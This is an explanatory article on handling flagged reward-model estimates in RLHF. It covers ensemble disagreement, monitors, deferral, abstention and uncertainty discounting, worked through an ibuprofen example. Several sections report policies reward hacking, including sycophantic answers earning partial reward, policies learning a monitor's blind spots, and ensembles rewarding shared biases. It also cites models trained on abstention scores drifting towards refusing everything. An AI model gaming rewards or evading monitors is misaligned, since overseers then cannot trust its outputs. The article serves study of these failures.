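# What to do when a reward estimate is flagged as unreliable: deferral, abstention and conservative fallback

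## What a reward flag is and what it can miss

A reward flag is a binary or graded signal that a developer should not trust a particular estimate of how good an AI system's output is. Developers commonly use such estimates to train chat assistants by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, and a function called the reward model learns from these comparisons which answers people tend to prefer. Training pushes the assistant, called the policy in this setting, towards answers that the reward model scores highly.

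People can judge only a small sample of answers, while the reward model scores every answer that training produces. Some of those scores are wrong. Training reinforces high-scoring answers, so it also reinforces answers whose scores are mistakenly high. A flag marks a score as suspect before this happens, or at least before it happens often. The right response depends heavily on what the flag means, which varies widely between kinds of flag.

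### From comparisons to a trained policy

Most reward models rest on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assigns each answer y to a prompt x a number r(x, y), and turns the gap between two numbers into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Equal scores mean that people prefer each answer half the time. A gap of 1 means that they prefer the higher-scoring answer 73% of the time, and a gap of 2 means 88%. To fit the model, a developer adjusts its parameters to reduce −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)) for each human comparison. If the model puts the winner 2 points ahead, this loss is 0.13. If it puts the loser 2 points ahead, the loss is 2.13 and the correction is much larger. The fitted model gives each answer a single score with no error bar, even when little data supports that score.

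Training the policy π then means maximising

average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

π_ref is the reference policy, the model before reward training. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(π / π_ref) over the policy's own answers. It is zero when the two models behave identically and grows as their behavior diverges. The constant β sets the strength of the penalty for diverging.

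This objective has an exact solution, and Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derive it in a few lines. Divide the objective by −β, so that maximising becomes minimising, and collect the terms under one logarithm. What remains is the average of log(π / (π_ref · e^(r/β))). The denominator does not sum to one over all answers, so divide it by its own sum, Z(x), to make it a proper probability distribution. The quantity to minimise is now the KL divergence between π and that distribution, minus log Z(x). Since Z(x) does not depend on π, and a KL divergence reaches zero only when its two distributions match, the best policy is

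π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The optimal policy depends exponentially on the reward, so errors in the reward can greatly change the probability of an answer. Suppose the reference policy assigns two answers equal probability, but the reward model mistakenly scores one of them 2 points higher. The optimal policy then makes that answer 7.4 times as likely as the other at β = 1, and 55 times as likely at β = 0.5.

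### Over-optimisation

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how bad this gets in practice in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, using a method that later work has widely copied. Because human labels are expensive, they used a large reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labellers and called its score the gold reward. This model labelled 100,000 comparisons. They trained smaller proxy reward models on most of these, optimised policies against the proxies, and tracked both the proxy and gold scores.

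Over-optimisation occurs when training keeps raising the estimated reward while true quality stalls or drops. In experiments, the proxy score kept climbing while the gold score, which represents true quality, rose, peaked and fell. The gap between the two scores measures how far over-optimisation has gone. Under best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers and keeps the one the proxy scores highest, the gold score followed d(a − b·d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence and the constants a and b depend on the reward model. This curve peaks at d = a/(2b), and the whole gain is gone by d = a/b. Reinforcement learning gave a slightly different curve, d(a − b·log d), which also rises and then falls. Larger proxies and more comparison data both improved the gold scores.

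A real training run has no gold curve, so a developer who sees the proxy score climbing has to guess whether the gold score is climbing too. Flags are meant to reduce this guesswork by marking individual reward estimates as unreliable.

### Where flags come from

The most common source of flags is disagreement between reward models. A developer trains several models that differ in random seed or data, and treats a wide spread in their scores as a warning. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of such methods, also covers versions that need less compute: several small scoring heads on one shared language model, several lightweight adapters, or a single model run repeatedly with random parts switched off.

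A flag can also be based on an input's distance from the training data. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) fitted a reward model whose last layer also computes how far an input lies from the model's training examples. This distance indicated unreliability reasonably well. On two standard benchmarks, accuracy fell as the distance rose, and unfamiliar datasets had higher distances than familiar ones.

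A reward model can also predict a distribution of scores, either as a mean and variance or without assuming a fixed shape. A wide or two-peaked distribution acts as the flag. In *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026), predictions with multiple peaks occurred more often for answers that human raters disagreed about. Preference pairs alone do not determine the mean and variance in a model that predicts them, so *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) adds coarse labels such as good, normal and bad to determine both.

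None of these is a dependable error detector. In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) found only a weak correlation between ensemble uncertainty and actual error, even in their best case. Using the uncertainty to choose which comparisons to label brought no significant improvement. *RewardUQ* found that no method was best in every case, and that the size of the underlying model and whether it had already been tuned for reward modelling mattered more than the choice of method.

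The remaining source is a monitor. Unlike the others, it looks for reward hacking, which is behaviour that earns high measured reward without doing what the developer wanted the reward to measure. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) use two kinds of monitor in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*. One is a probe, a small classifier that reads the policy's internal activations. The other is a second language model that reads the policy's output and rates it for reward hacking. Each gives a score, and a threshold turns the score into a flag. They set the threshold so that 5% of clean validation examples are flagged.

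One of their test environments shows how a monitor's flag differs from an uncertainty flag. The policy answers patients' questions, half of which suggest a wrong diagnosis. An answer that matches a physician's reference earns 1.0, and an otherwise incorrect answer that goes along with the patient earns 0.5. The reward function gives that 0.5 every time, so the score is certain even though it rewards the wrong behavior. An uncertainty flag marks a score that isn't known, while a monitor's flag marks an answer that earned its score the wrong way. More information can resolve uncertainty about a score, but it does little when the reward function consistently rewards hacking.

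### Ten scores for one answer

*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) illustrates reward uncertainty with an ensemble of ten models, eight of which give a suspect response a high reward while two give it a low one. The same split could arise when a patient on blood-pressure tablets asks whether a few days of ibuprofen for a sore back is fine, and the policy answers that it is. Eight reward models score the answer +2 and two score it −2. All ten give 0 to a second answer, which tells the patient to ask a pharmacist first.

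The disagreement matters because, at β = 1, a reward of +2 multiplies the odds of the "it's fine" answer against the pharmacist answer by 7.4, while a reward of −2 divides them by 7.4. The plain average of the ten scores is +1.2, which multiplies the odds by 3.3. More cautious ways of combining the scores give a lower reward.

What kind of uncertainty is this? Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of data, and more information can reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from real disagreement or noise in human preferences, and more data does not remove it. For a comparison between two answers, the variance of the outcome splits exactly into these parts:

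total variance = variance of p across models + average of p(1 − p)

where p is each model's probability that a person prefers the first answer. The first term is epistemic and the second aleatoric. In the ibuprofen case eight models say p = 0.88 and two say 0.12. The epistemic term comes to 0.093 and the aleatoric term to 0.105, for a total of 0.198. Nearly half of the doubt is the kind that a better-informed judge might clear up.

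Now suppose that all ten models scored both answers at 0. Every p is 0.5 and the total variance is 0.25, which is higher than before, but the epistemic term is zero because all the models predict that people would split evenly. A flag based on total uncertainty would give a stronger warning here than in the ibuprofen case, yet sending the comparison to a stronger judge would probably help little. Xu and colleagues use only the epistemic part of their estimate for this reason. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) also keeps two separate signals, one from the spread of an ensemble and one from the spread of human annotations.

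The ten models are ten attempts to learn the same preferences, so their eight-to-two split reflects how training went. It does not mean that one person in five would object to the ibuprofen answer. People may well be divided on the question too, but finding that out requires repeated ratings from people.

It matters that all ten models give the pharmacist answer a 0, because Bradley-Terry fitting uses only the gaps between scores for answers to the same prompt. Adding any constant C(x) to every score for a prompt leaves each predicted preference unchanged, so two reward models can be equally correct even if their scores for that prompt differ by a constant. This constant doesn't affect the optimal policy, because it multiplies every answer's weight by the same factor and dividing by Z(x) cancels that factor, but it can distort a flag.

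If the two dissenting models gave the pharmacist answer −4 instead of 0, the scores for the ibuprofen answer would still be eight at +2 and two at −2, so their variance would be the same and would still trigger the flag. But all ten models would now prefer the ibuprofen answer by exactly 2 points, so they would agree on the comparison. The raw variance would reflect only a difference in the models' zero points. Such differences can also cancel a real disagreement in the raw scores.

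This problem has two standard fixes. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) adds a small penalty to the fitting loss that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero, so that all the models share roughly the same centre. Xu and colleagues drop single-answer scores and train a model that takes both answers and outputs the gap directly. Without one of these steps, an ensemble flag computed from raw scores is likely to raise a fair number of false alarms.

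### Errors that every model shares

Failing to flag an unreliable estimate is worse than a false alarm, which at least gets someone's attention. If all ten models had scored the ibuprofen answer +2, the ensemble would not have flagged it, even if the answer was dangerous.

The classic demonstration of this problem comes from Eisenstein and colleagues, who pretrained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, differing only in random seed, and fine-tuned each one five times. This gave 25 reward models per task and size, with nearly identical accuracy on held-out data like the training data. On data from a different distribution, they disagreed much more. When two models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 answers, they chose different answers more than half the time on both the summarisation and the dialogue task. Ensembles benefited from this diversity.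 In best-of-n summarisation, answers chosen by a single large reward model won 85.3% of comparisons against the starting policy, compared with 87.3% for an ensemble with different fine-tuning seeds and 90% for one with different pretraining seeds.

In the dialogue task, about 8% of the answers in the preference data contained a list. After training against the ensemble, roughly half of the policy's answers did. Summaries doubled in length. A policy trained for factual accuracy learned to leave numbers out, since a summary that makes fewer claims has fewer chances to be wrong. All the members of the ensemble rewarded these habits, so there was no disagreement to detect. Optimisation had led the policy to produce outputs on which every reward model extrapolated in the same wrong direction.

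Those models were small by present standards, but newer ones show the same pattern. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models, four of them at or near the top of a leading benchmark. All five scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated flatly than when it was hedged. When a user suggested a wrong answer to a question the models could otherwise get right, they favoured the user's suggestion in 24% to 63% of cases. In the ibuprofen case, the patient was hoping for a yes, and the eight scores may be high partly because the answer gave one.

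Language models used as judges share errors just as badly. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge the logical relation between two sentences in each of 1,000 items, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 human annotators. Because the models' errors were correlated, the panel was worth only about 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one. The panel was unanimous on 319 items and wrong on 29 of them. A flag based on disagreement would have missed all 29 errors.

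Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that no statistic can find the judges' shared error from their scores alone. Each judge's score is the answer's true quality plus an error. Subtracting the same amount from every judge's error on an answer and adding it to that answer's true quality leaves all the scores unchanged. The same scores can therefore come from a good answer or from one that all the judges overrate. Telling these cases apart requires an extra assumption or something outside the panel, such as a person or a test with a known answer.

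Their formulas also show how much error can go undetected when disagreement between judges is the only signal. If each judge's error is the sum of a shared part with variance S and a private part with variance V, then with ten judges the expected disagreement is 0.9·V and the error variance of the average score is S + V/10. With V fixed at 1, raising S from 0 to 4 leaves the expected disagreement at 0.9 but increases the error variance from 0.1 to 4.1, which is 41 times as large.

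Ensembles are still useful, because averaging removes errors that the models don't share. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves a rate at which the average approaches the true reward as more reward models are added. In their own audit on school mathematics problems, Afrin and Shihab found that five judges picked slightly better answers than single judges did and overstated quality less. However, in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a policy trained against several evaluators on similar problems improved for a while, and then its accuracy fell while the ensemble's reward kept rising. The policy had found patterns of bad reasoning that most of the evaluators rewarded. Because evaluators can share errors in this way, the absence of a flag is much weaker evidence of safety than a flag is of trouble.

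### What a developer can do with a flag

In response to the eight-to-two split, a training pipeline can change the reward, discard the sample, get a better score from another source, or hold back the whole policy. A deployed system has no training update to adjust, so its options are about who makes the decision. All of the deployed system's options lower coverage, the share of cases in which it answers or acts on its own.

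| Stage | Response | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Discounting | The pipeline lowers the reward in proportion to its uncertainty. |
| Training | Penalty | The pipeline gives the sample a fixed or graded negative reward because of the flag. |
| Training | Screening | The pipeline drops the sample, which then contributes nothing to the update. |
| Training | Deferral | A stronger judge or a person scores the sample in place of the reward model. |
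| Training | Tighter KL penalty | The pipeline raises β and so holds the policy closer to the reference policy. |
| Deployment | Deferral | The system passes the decision to a person or a stronger judge. |
| Deployment | Fallback | A trusted policy or a safe default decides in place of the trained policy. |
| Deployment | Abstention | The system declines to answer or act. |

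## When acting on a flag beats trusting the estimate

Each of these responses has a drawback. A dropped sample may have been a good one, human review is expensive, and a system that keeps abstaining isn't much use. Trusting the estimate has no drawback unless the estimate is wrong. Whether to act on a flag therefore depends on the probability that the estimate is right and the value of each possible outcome, and a raw flag doesn't provide either of these.

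### The reject rule

The simplest version of the problem has two options, answering and abstaining. It comes from early work on machines that read printed characters, where Chow (1957) gave separate weights to errors, rejections and correct readings. The solution, known as Chow's rule, dates from 1970. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, state it for a scoring scheme that gives +1 for a right answer, −λ for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. If the answer is right with probability p, the expected score from answering is

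p · 1 + (1 − p) · (−λ) = (1 + λ)p − λ

If a right answer scores 1, a wrong answer scores −λ and abstaining scores 0, answering is better exactly when the probability of being right, p, is greater than λ/(1 + λ). This threshold is 0.5 at λ = 1, about 0.82 at λ = 4.5, and 0.99 at λ = 99. The rule assumes a decision-maker that already knows p and picks the better option. Che and colleagues prove that a model trained with these scores as its reward can instead drift towards refusing everything.

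Much of the literature uses losses instead of scores. An error has a loss of 1, a rejection has a loss of c, and the system rejects when its best answer has a probability of 1 − c or less. This is the same rule with c = 1/(1 + λ), so λ = 4.5 corresponds to a rejection loss of about 0.18. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, a survey by Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), points out that c has to stay below 0.5 when there are two possible labels. A coin flip has an average loss of 0.5, so guessing is better than rejecting if c is higher than that.

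### Asking as a third option

Suppose the patient who wants ibuprofen for a sore back is talking to a deployed system. The system can act on its estimate and say that a few days of tablets are fine, which is worth 10 if the estimate is right (probability p) and −90 if it is wrong. The fallback is to tell the patient to see a pharmacist first, which is slower and worth 2. The system can also ask an on-call clinician before deciding, which subtracts 1 from the value of the outcome.

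Without the clinician, acting is worth 10p − 90(1 − p) = 100p − 90. This exceeds the fallback's value of 2 when p is above 0.92.

Now add a clinician who is always right. With probability p the clinician approves and the system earns 10. Otherwise it falls back and earns 2. After paying for the question, asking is worth

10p + 2(1 − p) − 1 = 8p + 1

Asking beats the fallback when 8p + 1 > 2, so when p > 0.125. It beats acting when 8p + 1 > 100p − 90, so when p < 91/92, or about 0.989. The system should therefore fall back when p is below 0.125, ask when p is between 0.125 and 0.989, and act when p is above 0.989.

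A clinician who is right 90% of the time sometimes blocks a good answer and sometimes approves a harmful one. If the estimate is right, following the clinician is worth 0.9 · 10 + 0.1 · 2 = 9.2. If it is wrong, following the clinician is worth 0.1 · (−90) + 0.9 · 2 = −7.2. Asking is then worth

9.2p − 7.2(1 − p) − 1 = 16.4p − 8.2

This beats the fallback when p > 10.2/16.4, or about 0.62, and beats acting when p < 81.8/83.6, or about 0.98.

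| p | Act | Fall back | Ask, always right | Ask, right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | −80 | **2** | 1.8 | −6.6 |
| 0.50 | −40 | 2 | **5.0** | 0.0 |
| 0.80 | −10 | 2 | **7.4** | 4.9 |
| 0.95 | 5 | 2 | **8.6** | 7.4 |
| 0.985 | 8.5 | 2 | **8.9** | 8.0 |
| 0.995 | **9.5** | 2 | 9.0 | 8.1 |

With the less reliable clinician, the lower edge of the band moves a long way and the upper edge barely moves. When p is low, most of the clinician's mistakes are approvals of harmful answers, and each of those carries a loss of 90.

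Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* applied this three-way choice before language models existed. It describes LookOut, a program that read a user's email and could open the calendar, ask whether the user wanted to schedule something, or do nothing. The expected value of each option is a linear function of p, the probability that the user wants the service, and the program picks the option with the highest expected value. Asking is usually worse than acting when the user wants the service and better than acting when the user doesn't, so there are two thresholds instead of one.

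### What a question is worth

Decision theorists call the expected benefit of an answer, before its cost, the value of information. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) traces the idea to work by Lindley in 1956 and Howard in 1966. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, define it for language-model agents as

value of a question = average value of the best action after the answer − value of the best action now

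The agent should ask only if this gain exceeds the reward it loses by asking. In the ibuprofen case, the gain is largest at p = 0.92, where acting and falling back both have an expected value of 2. Asking a clinician who is always right raises the expected value to 0.92 · 10 + 0.08 · 2 = 9.36, a gain of 7.36. With the clinician who is right 90% of the time, the gain is about 5.9.

Dong and colleagues had language models estimate these quantities by listing hypotheses, assigning them probabilities, simulating possible replies and then updating the probabilities. They tested the method on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choice and online shopping. It matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions, even though some of those alternatives had a confidence threshold tuned for the task. The model supplies both the probabilities and the simulated replies, so an overconfident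 model will undervalue asking questions.

A question is useless if no answer would change what the system does, even if the answer would shift its beliefs a lot. At p = 0.3, approval from the 90% clinician raises the probability that the estimate is right to 0.27/0.34, or 0.79. That is still below the 0.92 threshold, so the system would fall back whatever the clinician said. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) states more generally that an answer has no positive information value if it changes neither the agent's beliefs, nor what it has permission to do, nor the value of its next actions. This is why *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) compares the value of asking with the value of acting now, and treats a version that seeks the most informative question as a separate baseline.

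*CAPTURE* (2026), which studies assistants that remember their users' preferences, gives a quick check for cases where every error incurs a loss of 1. If asking a question incurs a loss of κ and the answer is wrong with probability ε, always asking has an expected loss of κ + ε. This is better than not asking whenever κ + ε is lower than the error rate of the best decision made without asking. With κ = 0.05 and ε = 0.1, for example, a system should ask if it would otherwise be wrong more than 15% of the time.

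### Doubts that a question cannot settle

These calculations assume that the clinician knows something the system doesn't, which makes the uncertainty epistemic. Suppose instead that the system is choosing between two styles of answer that people simply disagree about, and that 92% of users like the one it favours. A second opinion from a randomly chosen person gives almost no information about the next user. The probability stays at 0.92 and the best action doesn't change, so the system loses 1 by asking and gets no benefit.

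Hendrickx and colleagues note that aleatoric uncertainty can also arise because the input lacks a relevant feature. Asking a user which style they prefer would settle the matter for that user, and asking which blood-pressure tablets a patient takes may remove a doubt that more opinions would not. A flag for aleatoric uncertainty is therefore a reason to ask for a missing fact, or to ask the person concerned, before consulting another judge.

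### The same flag at different stakes

In the ibuprofen case, an estimate with a 90% chance of being right isn't good enough to act on. If the worst outcome were −10 instead of −90, acting would be worth 20p − 10, or 8 at p = 0.9, and asking even a perfect clinician would be worth only 8.2. With the 90% clinician, the system should then act without asking, even though the flag is the same. Horvitz describes the same effect in LookOut, where an unwanted interruption does more harm when the user is deep in other work, so the threshold for acting should rise.

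Language models have not always made this adjustment when told the stakes. In *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?*, Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025) tested six models from 2024 on multiple-choice questions, telling them the points for a right answer, a wrong answer and a refusal. In one condition a right answer earned nothing and a wrong one lost a point, so refusing was always best. On a set of graduate-level science questions, the models refused only 6% to 42% of the time. When the same payoffs were presented as a pure gamble with no question to answer, they refused 93% to 99% of the time.

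Using separate calls for the answer, the confidence and the expected-value calculation raised scores at high stakes but lowered them slightly at low stakes. With +1 for a right answer and −8 for a wrong one, the average score on the science questions rose from −3.47 to −1.31. Refusing every question would have scored 0, so the models still answered far too often. A developer can avoid part of this problem by having the model supply only its probability of being right and using ordinary code to apply the threshold.

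### When most flags are false alarms

How often a flag is correct also depends on how common errors are. Suppose a monitor flags 5% of clean answers, as Wong and colleagues' monitors do, and catches 90% of hacks. If 1% of 10,000 answers are hacks, it flags 90 of the 100 hacks and 495 of the 9,900 clean answers, so 85% of its 585 flags are false alarms.

If hacking spreads to 20% of answers, the same monitor flags 1,800 hacks and 400 clean answers, so only 18% of its flags are false alarms. A flag late in a bad training run is therefore more likely to be correct than a flag at the start.

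A system should not ignore a flag merely because it is probably false. At the 1% rate, a flagged answer has about an 85% chance of being clean. With the ibuprofen payoffs, acting on that answer is worth about −5.4, falling back is worth 2, and asking the 90% clinician is worth about 5.7. The system should therefore ask, even though most of its questions will turn out to be unnecessary. Under Chow's scoring with λ = 4.5, however, the system should answer despite the flag, because 85% is above the 82% threshold. An unflagged answer in this example is clean about 99.9% of the time, which is enough to act on under either scoring.

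### Turning a graded flag into a probability

Chow's rule uses a probability, but most graded flags are in other units. For example, the ten reward models' scores for the ibuprofen answer have a standard deviation of 1.6. To learn how often answers with that spread are bad, a developer needs cases with known outcomes. If 170 of 200 past answers with a spread near 1.6 were good, then p is about 0.85 for answers like those. Matching scores to observed frequencies in this way is called calibration, and without it a threshold on the raw score is arbitrary.

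Calibration needs to be precise only near the threshold for acting, where mistakes can lead to large losses. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) notes that Chow's rule uses only which side of the threshold p falls on. With a rejection cost of 0.2, the threshold is 0.8, so p values of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision. But if the payoffs put the threshold between 0.85 and 0.95, a system that mistakes a true probability of 0.85 for 0.95 will act when it shouldn't, and might get −5 on average when it could have had 2.

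Deferring at the right overall rate isn't enough either, because a model can still defer on the wrong problems. In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) trained models to decide whether to solve a problem or hand it to a stronger system. One trained version chose to attempt 82.4% of a set of mathematics problems, almost exactly the 81.8% it could solve. Yet only 79.0% of its choices were correct, compared with the 81.8% that would have been correct if it had attempted every problem.

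Hendrickx and colleagues point out that using a single threshold for all inputs also assumes the flag is equally reliable on all of them. A spread of 1.6 might be ordinary on poems but a serious warning on medical questions. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule does not give the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes separate thresholds for different classes.

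Training can also undo calibration. In *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), training models for accuracy improved their answers in every setting but often weakened the models' own confidence signals. A probe refitted to each trained model held up better. A flag calibrated only before training is therefore likely to drift.

### Where the premises fail

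The payoffs in the ibuprofen example are invented, and real ones are often not much better founded. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) observes that practitioners usually don't know their error costs, and limits the share of rejected cases instead. This is practical when the real constraint is reviewers' time. If reviewers can handle 300 of the 585 flagged answers, the system sends them the 300 where a review is worth most. The limit still implies a judgment about how bad errors are, just as choosing a threshold of 0.95 implies that a wrong answer is 19 times as bad as a right answer is good. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) allows costs to vary between cases, using a form of Chow's rule in which each input has its own rejection cost and therefore its own threshold.

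The rule also treats each decision separately. At p = 0.93, acting is worth 3 points on average and falling back is worth 2, so without a clinician the system should act. Over 1,000 independent cases, it would make about 70 mistakes and earn roughly 3,000 points. But if all 1,000 answers depend on the same doubtful belief about one drug, there is a 7% chance of losing 90,000 points. The average is still 3,000, so Chow's rule gives the same result in both situations. A shared error does make asking a clinician much more attractive, because one question can settle all 1,000 cases. With a perfect clinician, asking raises the expected total to about 9,400.

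*Conservative classifiers* finds a related gap for inputs that differ from the training data. It derives a rule that minimises the worst-case expected loss from classifying a single input, then shows that applying this rule each time may not be best over many inputs. The better policy accounts for how often each input is likely to recur.

Independence is least plausible during training, because the policy changes in response to whatever the flag misses. Wong and colleagues simulated monitors that were right 70% or 90% of the time and made their mistakes at random. These prevented reward hacking at least as well as real monitors whose initial accuracy was equal or higher. The policy can learn a real monitor's blind spots because, unlike random mistakes, they follow a pattern. A value of p measured before training can therefore be far too high for the answers the policy later learns to produce.

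Finally, the fallback must have a known value. Chow's rule sets it at 0 and the ibuprofen example at 2, but sending a patient to a pharmacist could be worth much less if the pharmacy is closed and the patient is in severe pain. If the fallback is worth f, the system should act without asking when p > (90 + f)/100. At f = −20 that threshold drops from 0.92 to 0.70, so acting becomes the better choice when p is between those values. A developer who assumes declining is harmless will set the threshold too high when it does harm, so developers need separate evidence that a fallback is safe.

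## Discounting the reward by its uncertainty

The mildest way to act on a flag during training is to keep the sample and lower its reward. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, gives the general form as r − λ·s, where r is the estimated reward, s is an uncertainty score and λ sets the strength of the discount. An answer with an uncertain reward estimate therefore needs a higher r to match an answer with a reliable estimate, which keeps nearly all of its reward.

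Training favours answers with high scores, and a high average across several reward models is more likely to be an overestimate when their scores are widely spread. This is a reason to lower the average for such answers. For an answer picked at random, the average is a reasonable estimate, and there is no obvious reason to lower it.

### Three rules for an ensemble

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways of turning an ensemble's scores into one reward. Mean aggregation takes the average and ignores disagreement. Worst-case optimisation takes the lowest score. Uncertainty-weighted optimisation (UWO) takes

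average score − λ · variance of the scores

In the ibuprofen case, with eight scores of +2 and two of −2, the mean is 1.2 and the minimum is −2. The sample variance is 2.84, so UWO with λ = 0.5 gives 1.2 − 1.42 = −0.22. (Coste and colleagues divide by the number of models rather than by that number minus one, which gives a variance of 2.56 and a reward of −0.08.) The pharmacist answer gets 0 under every rule because all the models score it 0. Plain averaging therefore pushes the policy towards the ibuprofen answer, while taking the minimum or using UWO with λ = 0.5 pushes it towards the pharmacist answer. UWO favours the pharmacist answer once λ exceeds about 0.42.

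The worst-case rule has no setting to tune, but it discards a lot of information. It would give −2 whether one model or nine produced that estimate.

### The formula behind the rules

Hahami and colleagues show that all three rules are versions of a single formula. Imagine an adversary who wants the reward to be as low as possible and can shift weight between the ten scores. The adversary starts from the ensemble's own distribution p, which gives each score a weight of 1/10, and picks a new distribution Q at a cost of β times its KL divergence from p. The discounted reward is the lowest total the adversary can reach:

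minimum over Q of [average of r under Q + β · KL(Q ‖ p)]

The solution follows the same steps as the one for the optimal policy. Dividing by β turns the total into the KL divergence between Q and a distribution proportional to p · e^(−r/β), minus the logarithm of the average of e^(−r/β) over the ensemble. The adversary can bring the divergence to zero by matching that distribution. Multiplying by β again gives

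discounted reward = −β · log(average of e^(−r/β))

At β = 1, the adversary raises the two dissenting models' combined weight from 20% to 93%. This lowers the average reward to −1.73, and adding the 1.27 penalty for the shift gives a total of −0.46.

A very large β makes any shift too expensive, so the formula gives the mean. As β approaches zero, shifting becomes free and the adversary puts all the weight on the lowest score, which is the worst-case rule. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the formula reduces exactly to the mean minus variance/(2β), which is UWO with λ = 1/(2β). For other distributions this is only an approximation, and it fails badly when β is small compared with the spread of the scores:

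| β | Implied λ | Exact discounted reward | Mean − λ · variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.05 | 1.06 | 1.06 |
| 1 | 0.5 | −0.46 | −0.22 |
| 0.1 | 5 | −1.84 | −13.0 |

The last value is far below −2, the lowest score any model gave, so no reweighting of the ensemble could give a value that low. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the approximation as a default, because a handful of scores is weak evidence about the finer shape of a distribution. They suggest adding a skew correction for lopsided distributions. In the ibuprofen case at β = 1, that correction moves the estimate below −1, further from the exact value.

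At β = 1, the plain average multiplies the odds of the ibuprofen answer against the pharmacist answer by 3.3, while the exact discounted reward multiplies them by 0.63. The results differ because averaging the rewards gives the geometric mean of the ten models' separate multipliers, while the exact formula gives their harmonic mean, which small values dominate.

This calculation uses the same β for the adversary and for the policy's KL penalty. Hahami and colleagues do this for simplicity and note that the two constants serve different purposes. Coste and colleagues trained policies with a KL penalty of 0.01. With a shared β, that would imply λ = 50, but they report results with λ = 0.1. With λ = 50, UWO would give the ibuprofen answer a reward of about −141. The formula shows what the three rules have in common, but a developer still has to tune λ.

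A developer can also choose to be optimistic under uncertainty. Hahami and colleagues derive an optimistic version, β · log(average of e^(r/β)), by treating the reward as evidence that an answer is good and averaging over the possible rewards. In the ibuprofen case it gives 1.78, so disagreement raises the reward instead of lowering it. The argument for the pessimistic version is that training exploits overestimates, and how much it does so is an empirical question.

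### Early results and a weaker replication

Coste and colleagues used the gold-reward method of Gao and colleagues, with a 7-billion-parameter model standing in for human judgement. They trained five proxy reward models that differed only in random seed, and in some experiments they flipped 25% of the preference labels to simulate disagreement between annotators. In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 answers per prompt, the ensembles' final gold scores were up to about 30% higher than the average single model's with clean labels, and up to about 75% higher with noisy ones. Plain averaging also raised the score, so the gains did not all come from discounting. With noisy labels, however, averaging eventually over-optimised, while the two cautious rules did not.

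Over-optimisation was harder to control in reinforcement learning, where the cautious rules reduced it but did not stop it until Coste and colleagues added a KL penalty of 0.01. With a single reward model, stopping it took a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably lowered the final score. In the noisy-label runs, disagreement within the ensemble grew about 2.5-fold under plain averaging but only about 20% under UWO, whose discount kept the policy among answers that the reward models scored similarly.

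A later test with larger models found much smaller benefits. *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter policy against 8-billion-parameter reward models and had a language model compare its answers with GPT-4o's. With a single reward model, the policy's win rate peaked at 49.1% at step 640. Ensembles of five delayed the peak to step 896, but only the worst case raised it, slightly, to 50.3%. The peak was 47.8% for UWO and 47.0% for the mean.

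The paper's own method reached 54.7%. It trains one reward model to predict a mean and a spread, then subtracts λ times the average overlap between an answer's predicted distribution and those of other answers. Two distributions with a standard deviation of 1 have an overlap of 1 when their means match but only 0.14 when their means are 4 apart. An answer with a mistakenly extreme score can therefore avoid most of the discount if its predicted spread is narrow.

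### One adversary for the whole policy

UWO discounts every answer separately, as if the reward model could be wrong about all of them in the worst possible way at once. Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, argue that this is too pessimistic. Their method, AdvPO, needs only one reward model. The model's last layer multiplies a list of features e by a list of weights to produce a score, and AdvPO treats those weights as uncertain. For a single answer, the uncertainty is

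b · √(eᵀ M⁻¹ e)

where the matrix M summarises the features of the training examples and b sets the size of the confidence region. The value is large when an answer's features are unlike those in the training data.

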